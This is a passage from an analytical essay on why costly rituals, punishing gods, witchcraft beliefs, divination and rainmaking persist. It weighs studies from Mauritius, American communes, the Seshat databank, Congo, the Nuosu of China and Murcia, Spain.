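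A field study in Mauritius suggests that hardship can go with generosity too. *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (Xygalatas, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2013) compared two rituals from the Hindu festival of Thaipusam. In one, people sang and prayed together. In the other, the Kavadi, performers pierced themselves with needles and skewers and dragged carts by hooks in their skin for more than four hours before climbing barefoot to a temple. PsyPost's *Painful and extreme rituals enhance social cohesion and charity* reports a sample of 86 men, including performers, people who had only prayed, and people who had walked beside the Kavadi performers without being pierced. The researchers gave participants 200 rupees, about two days' pay, and let them donate anonymously to the temple. According to *Pain makes people more charitable* (2013), donations were almost twice as high after the ordeal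 as after the prayers. Men who reported more pain also gave more.

The men were not randomly assigned to the rituals, so the more generous may have chosen the harder one. They also gave to the temple that organised the ritual, so the gifts are clearer evidence of loyalty to the group than of general kindness. *The effects of extreme rituals on moral behavior* reports a later field experiment in which people could lie about a die roll. Watching an extreme ritual made people more honest, but performing one did not. If performers are no more honest than anyone else, their suffering is weak evidence that they will do their share of the work.

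### Displays that make a belief credible

In both Mauritian studies, the ritual was associated with better behaviour among people who had only watched. Screening doesn't explain this, because the watchers had endured nothing comparable that day. Joseph Henrich proposed a different account in 2009, in which the main audience for demanding rituals is people deciding what to believe.

Language makes it easy to spread claims that the speaker doesn't believe. Henrich argued that people therefore look for credibility-enhancing displays, actions that would be foolish if the speaker didn't hold the belief. Someone who says that a strange mushroom is safe is more convincing after eating one, and a preacher who gives away his property is more convincing about heaven than one who grows rich. In Henrich's mathematical model, a belief and a burdensome practice can spread together and remain stable, because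 seeing the practice persuades learners to accept the belief, which makes them willing to perform the practice.

The mushroom eater also gives observers evidence about the mushroom, since a poisonous one would make him ill, whereas the preacher shows only that he is sincere. Displays therefore help people detect liars, but not someone who is honestly mistaken about something nobody can check.

Displays of commitment might explain why children raised in a strict commune kept its faith, but they don't by themselves explain the difference between religious and secular communes. Secular reformers also gave up property and comfort for their ideas, and their followers could see that they were sincere.

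### Why a religious creed might outlast a secular one

Sosis and Bressler suggest that rituals work better when the beliefs behind them cannot be tested. Members of a secular commune typically expected a better life on earth, so a failed harvest or quarrels at meetings gave them evidence that the plan was not working. Members of a religious commune expected their greatest reward after death, and a failed harvest was not evidence against that. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, whom Bader and colleagues quote, wrote that religious communes "postpone potential failure until the next life".

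This argument fits the screening model above. In a secular commune, s is largely the satisfaction of helping to build a better society, and it shrinks as the society disappoints. Once s falls below the burden of the work, no set of rules can keep workers while excluding idlers. That would explain why extra requirements did not help secular communes. A reward in heaven need not shrink when harvests are poor, so a religious commune's rules can keep working through bad years.

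New Harmony, Indiana, housed first a religious commune and then a secular one. The Harmony Society, a celibate sect of German immigrants preparing for the return of Christ, built the town and sold it in 1825 to the reformer Robert Owen, who hoped to show that a rationally organised community would make people prosperous and good. His experiment collapsed within about two years, while the sect moved to Pennsylvania and lasted until 1905. Both groups had used the same land and buildings, but Owen had admitted almost anyone who came, so he would probably have had trouble with free riders whatever he had taught.

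The secular creeds were not necessarily truer than the religious ones. Many reformers made confident predictions about human nature that turned out to be wrong, and members who left a failing commune were responding sensibly to evidence. Experience counted against false beliefs, as the assumption that true beliefs win out implies, but only when it could test them. Untestable doctrines could survive whether they were true or false, so the beliefs that survived were not especially likely to be true.

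Not all secular beliefs are testable, and some religious ones are. Someone who joins a commune because they believe equality is right in itself has made no prediction that a bad harvest could refute, while some religious leaders promise healing or prosperity in this life. The kibbutzim show that secular communes can last. The first dates from 1909, and when Ruffle and Sosis wrote there were about 270, of which only 16 belonged to the religious federation. But the religious kibbutzim came through the Israeli economic crisis of the 1980s in better shape, while secular ones needed subsidies and debt relief.

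A belief also doesn't attract followers just because it can't be refuted. Many untestable doctrines have found none. Being irrefutable can help a belief last only after something else, such as a persuasive founder or a convincing display, has won it some followers.

### Founders, wealth and recruits

Religious communes may have lasted longer for reasons that have little to do with demanding rules or untestable beliefs, such as leadership. A founder believed to speak for God can settle a quarrel by appealing to doctrine, while a secular founder has to persuade people or outvote them. This would still be an advantage of religious belief, but it would come from obedience rather than from screening out less committed members.

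Wealth is another possible explanation, since a rich commune can survive a bad decade. *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* (Coşgel, 2021) reviews research on the Shakers, a celibate Protestant sect, which found that their farms were as productive as nearby family farms or larger commercial operations. Their success therefore did not depend on unusually productive farming. Matching their neighbours was still an achievement for people who earned no wages, and it is what one would expect if the Shakers had largely solved free riding.

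Differences in who joined are harder to rule out as an explanation. People who joined a strict sect may already have been more patient, more obedient or more closely related to one another than people who answered a secular reformer's advertisement. Immigrants who shared a foreign language, as the Harmonists did, also had fewer places to go if they wanted to leave. These differences could have made religious communes last longer even if their rules had no effect, and 30 religious communes are too few to separate the effects of factors that tend to occur together.

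Bader and colleagues tried to separate them with a larger, modern sample. They used directories from 1995 and 2000 to trace 454 American communes, of which 85 had disbanded in between. About 86% of the religious communes survived, compared with 78% of the others. After the researchers controlled for size, age, land ownership and several other characteristics, the effect of religion was no longer statistically significant. Communes that were larger, older or owned their land were more likely to survive. Religious communes were less likely to own their land (37% against 58%), so land ownership cannot explain their higher survival rate. Joining fees, compulsory income sharing and a rural location, all of which might discourage free riders, also had no significant effect.

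Bader and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that earlier researchers "almost invariably reached the wrong conclusion" about religion. Before the adjustments, the odds of survival were about 1.8 times as high for religious communes as for the rest. Afterwards the estimate was still about 1.5, but missing data had cut the sample to 233, and a real difference is harder to tell from chance in a smaller sample. Adjusting for age could also hide part of the effect. If religion helps communes last, religious communes will tend to be older, and the ones in this study were older by about three and a half years. The directories also left out traditional monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a Protestant group that holds property in common, so the comparison excluded some of the most demanding religious communes in the country.

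## Punishing gods and the growth of large societies

Members of a commune with a few dozen people can notice idlers and expel them, but people in a city can't keep track of everyone who cheats a stranger. Ara Norenzayan and his colleagues argue that belief in moralizing gods, who watch how people treat one another and punish wrongdoing, helped solve this problem. According to their "Big Gods" hypothesis, people who believe in such a god cooperate better with strangers, so their groups grow and the belief spreads with them.

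If belief in punishing gods helped societies grow, as the hypothesis holds, then beliefs that may well be false helped build the societies in which most people now live. Some evidence links belief in a punishing god to fairer behaviour towards strangers, but the evidence that this belief made societies larger is much weaker.

### Why a watching god might matter more in a city

In surveys of the anthropological record, powerful moralizing gods appear in fewer than 10% of the smallest societies but are common in large ones. Lorna Marshall, who studied hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari, wrote in 1962 that they did not expect their god to punish wrongs between people, and corrected or avenged them themselves. *Religion and Morality* summarises Norenzayan's explanation for the pattern, which is that in a small community everyone knows each other and cheats are easy to spot, whereas in a larger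 society people often deal with strangers and can cheat anonymously.

Some invented numbers show how belief might help. Suppose that a trader can gain 10 by cheating a customer and loses 50 if caught. In a village that catches 40% of cheats, the expected loss is 20, so cheating doesn't pay. In a city that catches 10%, the expected loss is only 5, so it does. A believer who also sees a one-in-ten chance of a divine punishment as bad as losing 100 expects to lose another 10, which makes 15 in all, and stays honest. In general, people stay honest when

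pF + qS > g

Here g is the gain from cheating, p and F are the chance and size of human punishment, and q and S are the perceived chance and size of divine punishment. The belief changes nothing in the village, where pF already exceeds g. It matters where human supervision is weak. Police or courts could have the same effect by raising p.

If no god punishes cheats, each believer in the city gives up an average gain of 5 at every chance to cheat. Like belief in the bulletproofing spells, belief in a punishing god then needs competition between groups to spread. Norenzayan and his colleagues suggest that groups with moralizing gods conquered others, had more children, attracted migrants and were copied.

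Believers might also recover some of the loss if other people trust them more. *Intuitive moral bias favors the religiously faithful* reports experiments in which people intuitively associated good conduct with faith. A reputation for piety could therefore bring in business, particularly if believers demonstrate their piety through a demanding practice such as fasting.

### Coins, cups and distant strangers

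A team led by Benjamin Purzycki tested whether people who believe in punishing gods treat strangers more fairly. In the summer of 2013, the team studied 591 people in eight communities, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, villagers on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu and Tyvans in southern Siberia. It released the data in *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project*.

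Each player received 30 coins, two cups and a die with sides of two colours. For every coin, the player mentally chose a cup and then rolled the die. If one colour came up, the coin went into the chosen cup; otherwise it went into the other cup. In one game, the cups belonged to the player and to a stranger of the same religion who lived far away. In another, they belonged to a local and a distant member of that religion. Because no one else knew which cup a player had chosen, players could cheat undetected.

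An honest player puts an average of 15 coins in each cup, and between 10 and 20 about 96% of the time. A player who gives a stranger 11 coins may therefore be honest, so researchers can detect cheating only from a group's average. If one player in five ignored half of the rolls that favour the stranger, the group's average would fall from 15 to 13.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference from an honest group, researchers would need about 80 players in each group, which is more than most of the eight communities could supply on their own.

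Purzycki's team reported in 2016 that people who thought their moralizing god was more punishing and knowledgeable gave more coins to the distant stranger in both games. In 2019 Martin Lang and colleagues extended the research to 2,228 people in 15 societies and added a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share. Belief in a watchful, punishing god again predicted fairer treatment of distant members of the same religion. The results for recipients of other religions varied from place to place, so it is unclear how much such beliefs would help an empire with several faiths.

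These studies are the best evidence for the first link in Norenzayan's argument, because they used real money and tested many people besides university students. But researchers can't randomly assign people's beliefs about god. Someone who cares about fairness may picture a stricter god, in which case the fairness would explain the belief.

It is also unclear whether a god has to care about morality for belief in it to increase cooperation. *Gods are watching and so what?* describes earlier individual-level studies as inconclusive. Its own analysis of two economic games, using data from up to 15 field sites, found no reliable link across cultures between how much people thought a god cared about morality and how cooperatively they played. Belief in any spirit that watches and punishes may be enough, which would fit the general idea of supernatural punishment but weaken the case that moralizing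 gods in particular made large societies possible.

Belief in a punishing god seems to discourage wrongdoing more than belief in a kind one. *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* describes research in which students who thought of God as punitive and angry were less likely to cheat on an academic task than those who thought of God as comforting and forgiving. The paper also compared 67 countries and found less crime where more people believed in hell and more crime where more believed in heaven. Countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be strong evidence of cause.

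Religious people's reports of their own behaviour are a poor guide to how they act. A 2024 meta-analysis by Kelly, Kramer and Shariff found that religiosity correlated with helpful behaviour at about 0.15 when people reported on themselves, but at only about 0.06 when researchers measured what they did. At 0.06, religiosity accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in helpful behaviour between people. But religiosity is a broader trait than belief in a punishing god, so the specific belief could have a larger effect.

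### Reminding people of God

Researchers can't assign beliefs to people, but they can prompt people to think about religion. In 2007 Azim Shariff and Norenzayan asked 50 people to unscramble sentences, which for half of them included words such as "God" and "divine". Each person then divided $10 between themselves and an anonymous stranger. Those who had seen the religious words gave an average of $4.22, compared with $1.84 for the others.

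In a second experiment, with 75 people, some participants saw words such as "jury" and "police" instead. They gave $4.44, compared with $4.56 for those who saw religious words and $2.56 for a neutral group. If the religious words worked by making people feel watched, words about courts and police can apparently do the same. Or both sets of words might have reminded people of rules they already accepted.

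In 2015, Gomes and McCullough repeated the main elements of the second experiment with 650 people and found no effect of religious words. The following year, Shariff and colleagues pooled 93 experiments on such reminders, which psychologists call religious priming. They found an overall effect on behaviour, but not a reliable one among people who weren't religious. The hypothesis predicts this difference, since a reminder of God should worry only someone who thinks God may be watching. But experiments that find nothing are less likely to be published, which can make an effect look larger than it is. When Michiel van Elk and colleagues reanalysed the pooled data, the effect disappeared under one standard correction for this problem but remained under another.

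The large replication deserves more weight than the original experiments because its design was fixed in advance and its sample was much larger. But it doesn't show that belief in God has no effect on conduct. Unscrambling a few words is a much weaker influence than a lifetime of sermons, and people who believe that God always watches may not need reminding.

### Witchcraft and trust in Congo

Some people expect punishment from witches as well as from moralizing gods. A 2010 survey of about 25,000 people in 19 sub-Saharan African countries found that 45.6% believed in witchcraft, although 96% were Christian or Muslim. Some scholars think such beliefs keep order where the state is weak, because people are afraid to cheat someone who might retaliate by supernatural means. In an experiment in Burkina Faso, people who had just discussed jealousy, moral behaviour and traditional religion were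 more generous in a game afterwards. This fits the idea, although discussing morality without religion might have had the same effect.

*Traditional Supernatural Beliefs and Prosocial Behavior* (Lowes, Le Rossignol and Nunn, 2022) reports a less favourable result from the north of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The researchers recruited 520 people in a city and 600 in 50 villages. Participants played games with anonymous partners but learned each partner's age group, sex, education and religious beliefs, including how strongly the partner believed in *bokoko*, a Lingala word that covers witchcraft, sorcery and the power of ancestors. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one partner who believed strongly in *bokoko* and one who believed less strongly or not at all.

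In one game, participants divided 1,000 Congolese francs, about half a day's wage, between themselves and their partner. In another, they chose which of two strangers would decide how much to give them. In a third, both players began with 2,000 francs, and the participant could pay 200 to raise or cut the partner's money by 1,000. Participants gave strong believers less, chose them less often and were more willing to destroy their money. The effects were in the same direction in the city and the villages, and all were statistically significant except the one for the first game in the villages. Participants who were themselves strong believers treated other believers just as badly.

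Participants also associated people who held strong traditional beliefs with dishonesty, jealousy and selfishness, and thought that others would find it more acceptable to treat these believers badly. About 60% said that witchcraft or other supernatural means had harmed them in the past, so it is understandable that they thought a neighbour with strong traditional beliefs might be planning an attack.

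The experiment tests how people treat believers, so it leaves open whether fear of witchcraft makes believers more generous. The anonymity of the games may also have weakened any fear of retaliation. But the results do count against the idea that supernatural beliefs sustain cooperation by making believers seem trustworthy. Traditional beliefs in the region lack a god who judges conduct and sends people to heaven or hell, so Norenzayan's hypothesis is consistent with the results if it applies only to gods who punish people for wronging one another. That narrower hypothesis needs evidence that a god's moral concern matters, which the 15-site study did not find.

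### The dispute over which came first

If moralizing gods helped societies grow, they should appear before or during that growth. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues published a test of this in *Nature*, using Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies century by century. The study covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, according to LSE's *a fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*. They concluded that moralizing gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people. Complexity Science Hub's *Complex Societies Gave Birth to Big Gods* called such gods a consequence of complex societies, not a cause.

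In 2019, Beheim, Spicer, Willard and others circulated an objection to how the study had handled missing data. The full critique, *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021), showed that 490 of the 801 observations in the analysis, or 61%, had originally been marked "unknown". Whitehouse and his colleagues had treated them all as evidence that a society had no moralizing gods, and didn't say so in their description of the method.

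Most of the unknowns came from smaller societies without writing, where nobody had recorded what people believed, so the method almost guaranteed that moralizing gods would seem to arrive late. In Hawaii, moralizing gods first appeared in the data when Europeans came and wrote about local beliefs. In the 12 regions in the main comparison, only one observation recorded a known absence of moralizing gods before their first recorded presence, and other historians disputed it.

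The result was also sensitive to dating. When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance of the gods back by one century, the smallest unit of time in the databank, the main finding reversed and complexity rose faster after the gods appeared than before. In statistical models that didn't count unknowns as absences, the likely arrival of the gods was on average about 950 years earlier than their first record.

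Norenzayan and his frequent co-author Joseph Henrich were among the critics, so they had a stake in the outcome. But the count of missing values does not depend on anyone's sympathies, and it was enough to invalidate the 2019 result. The critique is strong evidence that the original data could not settle the order of events. It is much weaker evidence that the gods came first, because once the unknowns are removed, the remaining records contain hardly any cases where the gods are known to have been absent before they first appear. Any estimate of when people adopted them therefore relies heavily on extrapolation.

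Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted the paper in 2021, then expanded the databank and repeated the work. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022) reported that the correction did not significantly change their main findings.

In a related analysis, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021) also tested other possible causes. They scored each society on seven features of its religion, such as whether supernatural punishment was certain, whether it fell on the guilty individual and whether it applied to rulers. A society with all seven scored 1, and each missing feature halved the score, so a society with five scored 0.25. In the 19 regions where societies passed a level of complexity typical of about 200,000 people, moralizing religion reached high levels about 300 years later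 on average.

The researchers then tested whether a society's religion in one century predicted its complexity in the next, controlling for its earlier complexity, military technology, use of cavalry and farming. The estimated effect of religion was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Warfare and productive farming predicted increases in both complexity and moralizing religion. Turchin and colleagues concluded that complexity and moralizing religion tend to occur together because they have the same causes.

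They also tried a weaker measure, which counted a society as soon as it had any one of the seven features. This moved the first appearance back by about 1,000 years on average, but religion still had no detectable effect on complexity.

Unknown beliefs remained a problem. If the sources showed that a feature was absent at one date, the team generally assumed it had also been absent earlier, unless there were signs of rapid cultural change such as conquest. This is more defensible than treating every gap as an absence, but it still favours late dates for a feature's first appearance. The team reached the same overall conclusion when it left out the unknown cases, though doing so gives more weight to later and better-documented societies.

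Purzycki and others objected to the inferred absences and the statistics, and used a simulation to argue that the method couldn't identify causes. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues replied in *Big Gods and big science* (2022) that the critics had overlooked more than 400 pages of historical narratives and tables justifying the coding, and that the simulation rested on false assumptions about how the data arose. The documentation answers the charge that the team had no basis for its codes, but it can't show what people believed where nobody wrote it down.

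The reanalysis makes it less likely that belief in moralizing gods drove the first growth of large societies. It is weaker evidence against a later version of Norenzayan's hypothesis, in which this belief helped societies that were already large hold together. Turchin and colleagues measured complexity by factors such as population, territory and levels of government, so a religion that kept a kingdom from breaking up without enlarging it might barely affect their measure. Comparing how long similar states lasted with and without moralizing religion would be a better test of the later version.

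### Punishing spirits in the Pacific

Researchers can also reconstruct the order of events from family trees of languages. In 2015 Joseph Watts and colleagues did this for 96 Austronesian cultures, whose related languages are spoken from Madagascar to Easter Island. If several closely related cultures share a belief, their common ancestor probably held it too. Researchers apply this reasoning across the whole tree to estimate whether a belief usually arose before or after political complexity.

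Watts and his colleagues distinguished belief in moralizing high gods (supreme or creator gods concerned with human morality) from a broader category of belief in supernatural punishment, which included punishment by ancestors and lesser spirits. The broader beliefs tended to come before complex political organisation and seemed to promote it, while belief in moralizing high gods tended to come after it.

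This supports a modified hypothesis that fear of local spirits helped villages to unite under chiefs, and grander gods arrived later. But it conflicts with the finding by Turchin and colleagues that even minimal beliefs in supernatural punishment had no effect on social complexity. They point out that reconstructions from language trees can depend heavily on their assumptions. Their own world sample, however, relies on written records, which Pacific societies mostly lacked until Europeans arrived. The Pacific societies also belong to one family of cultures, which may have followed a path that others did not. In a commentary on Norenzayan's work, Watts and Atkinson (2016) similarly criticize the evidence on cooperation as too narrow, because it has concentrated on the God of Judaism, Christianity and Islam.

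Belief in supernatural punishment in the Pacific sometimes served some people more than others. Polynesian *tapu*, sacred prohibitions that people feared to break, may have helped chiefs keep their position. Chiefs had good reason to encourage this fear whether or not it helped the community as a whole.

### Wanting other people to believe

This suggests a different explanation for the spread of punishing gods, which Fitouchi and Singh developed in 2022. People want others to behave well and think the threat of supernatural punishment will help, so they spread stories about gods who punish theft, adultery or disobedience. In the earlier example, a customer benefits if the trader fears God, whether or not the customer does. Parents, neighbours and rulers have similar motives, and warning someone about divine punishment takes very little effort.

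Misfortune can give listeners the reason they need to accept the warning. When a thief falls ill, people can easily see the illness as a punishment, but few keep track of the thieves who stay healthy. Nicolas Baumard and Pascal Boyer add that a god who gives people what they deserve fits ordinary intuitions about fairness. On either account, belief in divine punishment could become common without making anyone more honest or giving groups that hold it an advantage over groups that don't.

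Evidence that believers behave better doesn't distinguish these accounts from Norenzayan's, because people who promote punishing gods might be right that the threat works. Evidence that belief has no effect on behaviour would be more useful, since only Norenzayan's hypothesis requires an effect. Researchers could also test what makes people promote the belief. For example, they could randomly expose some people to cheating in a game. Fitouchi and Singh's account predicts that those people would become keener for others to believe in divine punishment.

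The content of the rules offers another test. If people use gods to control others, the gods should punish whatever bothers those with the most influence over religious teaching, such as disobedience to chiefs or husbands. If competition between groups shaped the rules, they should more often restrain the powerful as well, because a ruler who robs his subjects weakens the group. Many religions have both kinds of rule, so it would be useful to check which kind becomes more common as competition between groups intensifies.

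Baumard and his colleagues have also proposed that moralizing religions arose because growing prosperity made people more patient and more interested in self-control. The evidence for this is weak. *Material security, life history, and moralistic religions* compared field sites and found that people in more secure communities tended to say that local gods cared more about morality. However, the estimated slope was 1.32, with a plausible range from −1.31 to 3.96, so the data are also consistent with no relationship or a negative one. Turchin and colleagues found that farming productivity predicted moralizing religion, most strongly at intermediate levels. But farming productivity is a poor measure of how well ordinary people lived, because elites could take much of the surplus.

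A promise of justice after death may also have helped moralizing religions survive failures, as it may have helped the religious communes. In a commentary on the work of Turchin and colleagues, the historian Alan Strathern suggested that such religions could withstand military defeat better than religions whose gods offered only worldly help. This could help a religion spread from one kingdom to the next even if it did not benefit the kingdoms.

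### How much of the hypothesis survives

The link between belief in a punishing god and fair treatment of distant fellow believers has reasonable support, since it appeared in two large studies of very different societies. It is still uncertain whether the belief causes the fairness. The claim that such belief made societies grow has much less support. The best attempt to test it worldwide found no effect, and the Austronesian evidence in its favour concerns local spirits and ancestors as much as gods.

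Moralizing religions have spread along with large states, but this would also have happened if states grew for military and economic reasons and then imposed their religion on the people they conquered.

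## Divination and rainmaking

The beliefs in the earlier cases may have spread because they helped the groups that held them, but divination and rainmaking are harder to explain that way. Diviners claim to reveal hidden facts, such as the cause of an illness or the sex of an unborn child, by methods with no plausible connection to those facts. Rainmakers claim to end droughts. The methods don't work, and many of them use up people's money, animals and time. Yet most human societies, possibly all, have practised divination.

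Hong and Henrich propose that people consult diviners because they want accurate information, and keep doing so because they overestimate how often they get it. If so, a false belief can last for centuries without helping anyone. Fieldwork in China supports this account, but there is very little data to support the hidden benefits that other scholars have proposed.

### Dreams, droughts and poisoned chickens

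The Nuosu, a people of Sichuan province in south-west China, have several folk methods for predicting a child's sex, and the one they discuss most relies on dreams. They expect a boy if a pregnant woman or a close relative dreams of a gun or a knife, and a girl if the dream is of earrings or a bracelet. The prediction matters to them because only sons carry on the family line. Hong, in *Ghost, Divination, and Magic among the Nuosu*, notes that no professional diviners there rely on dreams, so nobody makes a living from this belief.

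The Nuosu pay ritual specialists to find out which ghost has made someone ill. The specialist breaks an egg into a bowl of water and reads the bubbles. A second reading, from the cracks in a sheep's scorched shoulder blade, can be used to check whether a particular sacrifice will satisfy the ghost. When Hong had an egg reading in 2019, the specialist told him that his father's dead sister was harming his health, but Hong's aunt was alive. Villagers who heard about the reading always asked whether his father really had a dead sister, so they evidently cared whether it was right.

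In imperial China, rainmaking was a government duty. Officials prayed to local gods, displayed images of dragons and collected lizards because they looked like dragons. In the drought of 1078, the governor Zeng Gong tried five methods in 20 days. The first Ming emperor told a god that he would ruin its shrine unless rain fell within three days. In *Magic and Empiricism in Early Chinese Rainmaking*, Hong, Slingerland and Henrich (2024) conclude from the historical records that such rituals were practical attempts to bring rain, disagreeing with scholars who regard them as symbolic.

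The Azande of central Africa consulted a poison oracle, which the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described in 1937. A man who suspected a neighbour of bewitching him had poison fed to a chicken and asked the poison to kill the bird if the neighbour was guilty. He then had a second chicken poisoned and asked the poison to spare it if the neighbour was guilty. The verdict counted only if one bird died and the other lived. When the two results conflicted, people could blame a bad batch of poison, a broken taboo or witchcraft, much as Congolese villagers blamed broken conditions when supposedly bulletproof men died.

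Hong and Henrich take repeated divination as a sign that people wanted the truth. Ancient Greek generals, for instance, sometimes repeated a divination after a favourable answer, which would make little sense if they only wanted to raise morale. But repeating a divination can look rigorous without filtering anything out. A Nuosu client who gets an unfavourable sign from the shoulder blade repeats the process until a favourable one appears, so it always ends by approving some sacrifice.

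### How a useless method gets a good reputation

In Hong and Henrich's model, each person keeps a running tally of evidence that a method works (α) and evidence that it doesn't (β). The person's estimate of how often it works is

estimate = α / (α + β)

In the model, the tally defines a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely the person thinks each possible success rate is. The person's estimate is the average of this distribution. Personal experience, other people's stories and seeing others use or avoid the method add to the tally. When a problem arises, the person draws a success rate at random from the distribution and uses the method if that rate, multiplied by the benefit of success, exceeds the cost. Hong and Henrich simulated many generations, each learning from the one before. In the main simulations, the method's actual success rate was 10%.

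People can overrate a method because it seemed plausible to them from the start. In the simulations, the average estimate rose from 11% to 22% to 34% as the starting value of α was raised from 1 to 10 to 20. Evidence never fully corrected this prior belief because every new generation started with it.

Underreporting of failures can mislead even someone with no such prior. Suppose that a dream method is right half the time, as a coin would be, and that people report its failures only 40% as often as its successes. For every 100 predictions, a learner hears of 50 successes and 20 failures, so the method appears right in

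0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 71%

of the reports. The table shows what three learners would conclude. The believer starts as if she had already seen eight successes and two failures, the sceptic as if she had seen the reverse, and the undecided learner as if she had seen one of each.

| Learner | Starting estimate | After the 70 selective reports | After all 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 80% | 72.5% | 53% |
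| Undecided | 50% | 71% | 50% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 65% | 47% |

Selective reports lower the believer's estimate a little, but they persuade the sceptic that the method is right about two thirds of the time. With more reports, all three would approach 71% rather than the true figure of 50%. Personal experience barely helps. If the believer then sees two correct and two wrong predictions in her own family, her estimate falls only from 72.5% to 71.4%. She could correct for the missing failures if she knew how many there were, but people don't tell her when they are withholding one.

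Other people's behaviour also misleads observers. If a cure is worth 20 times the price of a ritual, it makes sense to pay for any ritual with more than a 5% chance of working. An onlooker who sees a respected neighbour pay may conclude that the neighbour is confident, when he is only desperate. Paying for a ritual can therefore make people's belief look stronger than it is, even when nobody is pretending. In the simulations, this error had a smaller effect than a strong prior. When success was worth five times the cost, few people used the method and the average estimate was about 9%. When success was worth ten or twenty times the cost, the average estimate was roughly 14%.

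Sulik, Efferson and McKay (2021), in *Collectively Jumping to Conclusions*, found that people who could see how others gathered data were more likely to decide on too little evidence and made more costly mistakes.

Hong and Henrich's model also assumes that learners ignore how often a good outcome would have happened anyway. This is a separate mistake from overestimating the success rate. Someone who heard about every dream prediction would learn that dreams are right half the time, but she would still have to realise that guessing does equally well.

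### What the Nuosu said about their own methods

In fieldwork between 2019 and 2021, Hong found signs of both mistakes. He asked people about predictions of a child's sex that they had experienced or heard about, and repeated the question about failures so that they would not overlook any. The 39 people who recalled at least one prediction reported a success rate of 94%. Only two mentioned any failures. One had medical training and doubted the methods. The other had dreamed of girls' things seven times, had a boy every time, and concluded that her dreams worked in reverse.

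If the methods are really right half the time, people would have to mention failures only about 6% as often as successes to produce a figure of 94%. Hong suspects that memory also contributes, since a family that has just had a boy may come to remember a dream about a knife.

He also asked 72 people whether they would tell others about a friend's healing ritual. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average willingness was 4.01 if the friend had recovered and 3.25 if not. Some were reluctant to report a failure because they didn't want to dwell on bad news, and others because they didn't want to harm the reputation of the specialist, who was often a friend or relative and might put a curse on critics. Students at nearby colleges, who were asked about hospital treatment instead, also preferred to share good news, but the gap was smaller (3.70 against 3.34).

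These answers describe what people say they would do in a hypothetical case, and the preference for good news seems too weak to produce a 94% success rate by itself. The answers support the view that underreporting is one of several causes of overconfidence.

Hong also asked people to rate a diviner who correctly predicted the sex of 50 babies out of 100. Of 159 people, more than half called such a diviner mediocre, and more than a quarter rated the diviner's ability high or very high. He then asked how many someone with no ability would get right by guessing. The average of 114 answers was 26, and fewer than 15% of people said 50. The idea of guessing at random was so unfamiliar that interviewers had to act it out by pointing at imaginary pregnant women with their eyes closed, so some of the answers may reflect confusion. But a complete and honest record of 50% would look like skill to anyone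 who really thinks that guessers are right a quarter of the time.

A group of 85 Nuosu estimated on average that magic and divination work 66% of the time. Since many illnesses pass on their own, this might be a fair estimate of how often patients recover after a healing ritual. If so, the group's only mistake would be to think the ritual caused the recovery.

### Why rain follows prayer

Keeping written records doesn't prevent selective reporting. For the Song dynasty (960–1279), China's official histories mention 179 rituals to bring or stop rain or snow. They report success after 37 and failure after two, and give no outcome for the other 140. Some of the missing outcomes may have been successes, but counting only the stated results gives a success rate of 95%. The standard for success was also loose. Under the Qing dynasty, the histories sometimes credited a ritual with rain that fell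 as much as 30 days later.

Some Chinese scholars understood the problem. In the twelfth century, Lü Zuqian remarked that an ancient chronicle recorded only dozens of successful divinations from a period of 222 years, during which people had perhaps performed tens of thousands in all.

Trying many methods also makes it more likely that some useless ones will appear to work. Suppose that officials try 100 useless methods ten times each, and that rain has a 30% chance of following any attempt. By luck alone, about ten methods will appear to succeed five times out of ten, four will appear to succeed six times and one will appear to succeed seven times. Officials who sensibly keep the methods with the best records will therefore keep useless ones.

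Even a complete record of a single method can mislead, because people pray for rain at particular times. Espín-Sánchez, Gil-Guirado and Ryan (2023), in *Praying for Rain*, point out that in some places the daily chance of rain rises as a dry spell goes on. If the chance is 2% in the first month and 6% after two months, a priest who begins to pray after two months will see rain three times as often as people did in the first month, when nobody was praying. Where the chance of rain stays flat or falls during a drought, this timing does not make prayer look effective.

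The Catholic church in Murcia, Spain, has prayed for rain since at least the fourteenth century. It usually began during a drought, continued until rain fell, and then declared success. Espín-Sánchez and his co-authors compared church records from 1600 to 1836 with the town council's separate records of notable rainfall. Notable rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed in the previous month. Prayer still predicted rain when they compared days within the same month of the year, so the seasons explain only part of the link.

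They then gathered information on 1,208 ethnic groups worldwide, of which at least 39% traditionally held rain rituals. About 44% of groups held them where the chance of rain rose during a dry spell, compared with about 30% where it did not. Once the researchers took this pattern into account, groups in drier climates were no more likely to pray for rain. Groups that depended on intensive farming were more likely to, presumably because they had more to lose. The researchers had to estimate each group's rainfall pattern from modern weather stations, and groups differ in many other ways. Still, if the rituals were purely symbolic, it is hard to see why they would be more common where they seem to work.

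Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, offers an explanation of how people can form false beliefs without being influenced by others. Rain just after a ceremony is striking, whereas one more dry day is unremarkable. Ignoring weak evidence is usually a sensible way to save effort, but people who do so will notice the few confirmations and disregard the many small signs of failure. Compte suggests that this is why nurses on maternity wards may believe that a full moon brings more births.

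### Proposed hidden uses

Following a worthless prediction might still do people good. In 1957 the sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore argued this about the Naskapi, caribou hunters in Labrador. When food was short, they heated a caribou's shoulder blade and used the cracks and burnt spots to decide where to hunt. Moore suggested that this sent them in more or less random directions. It would stop them from returning too often to places where they had hunted well, so the caribou could not learn to avoid those places.

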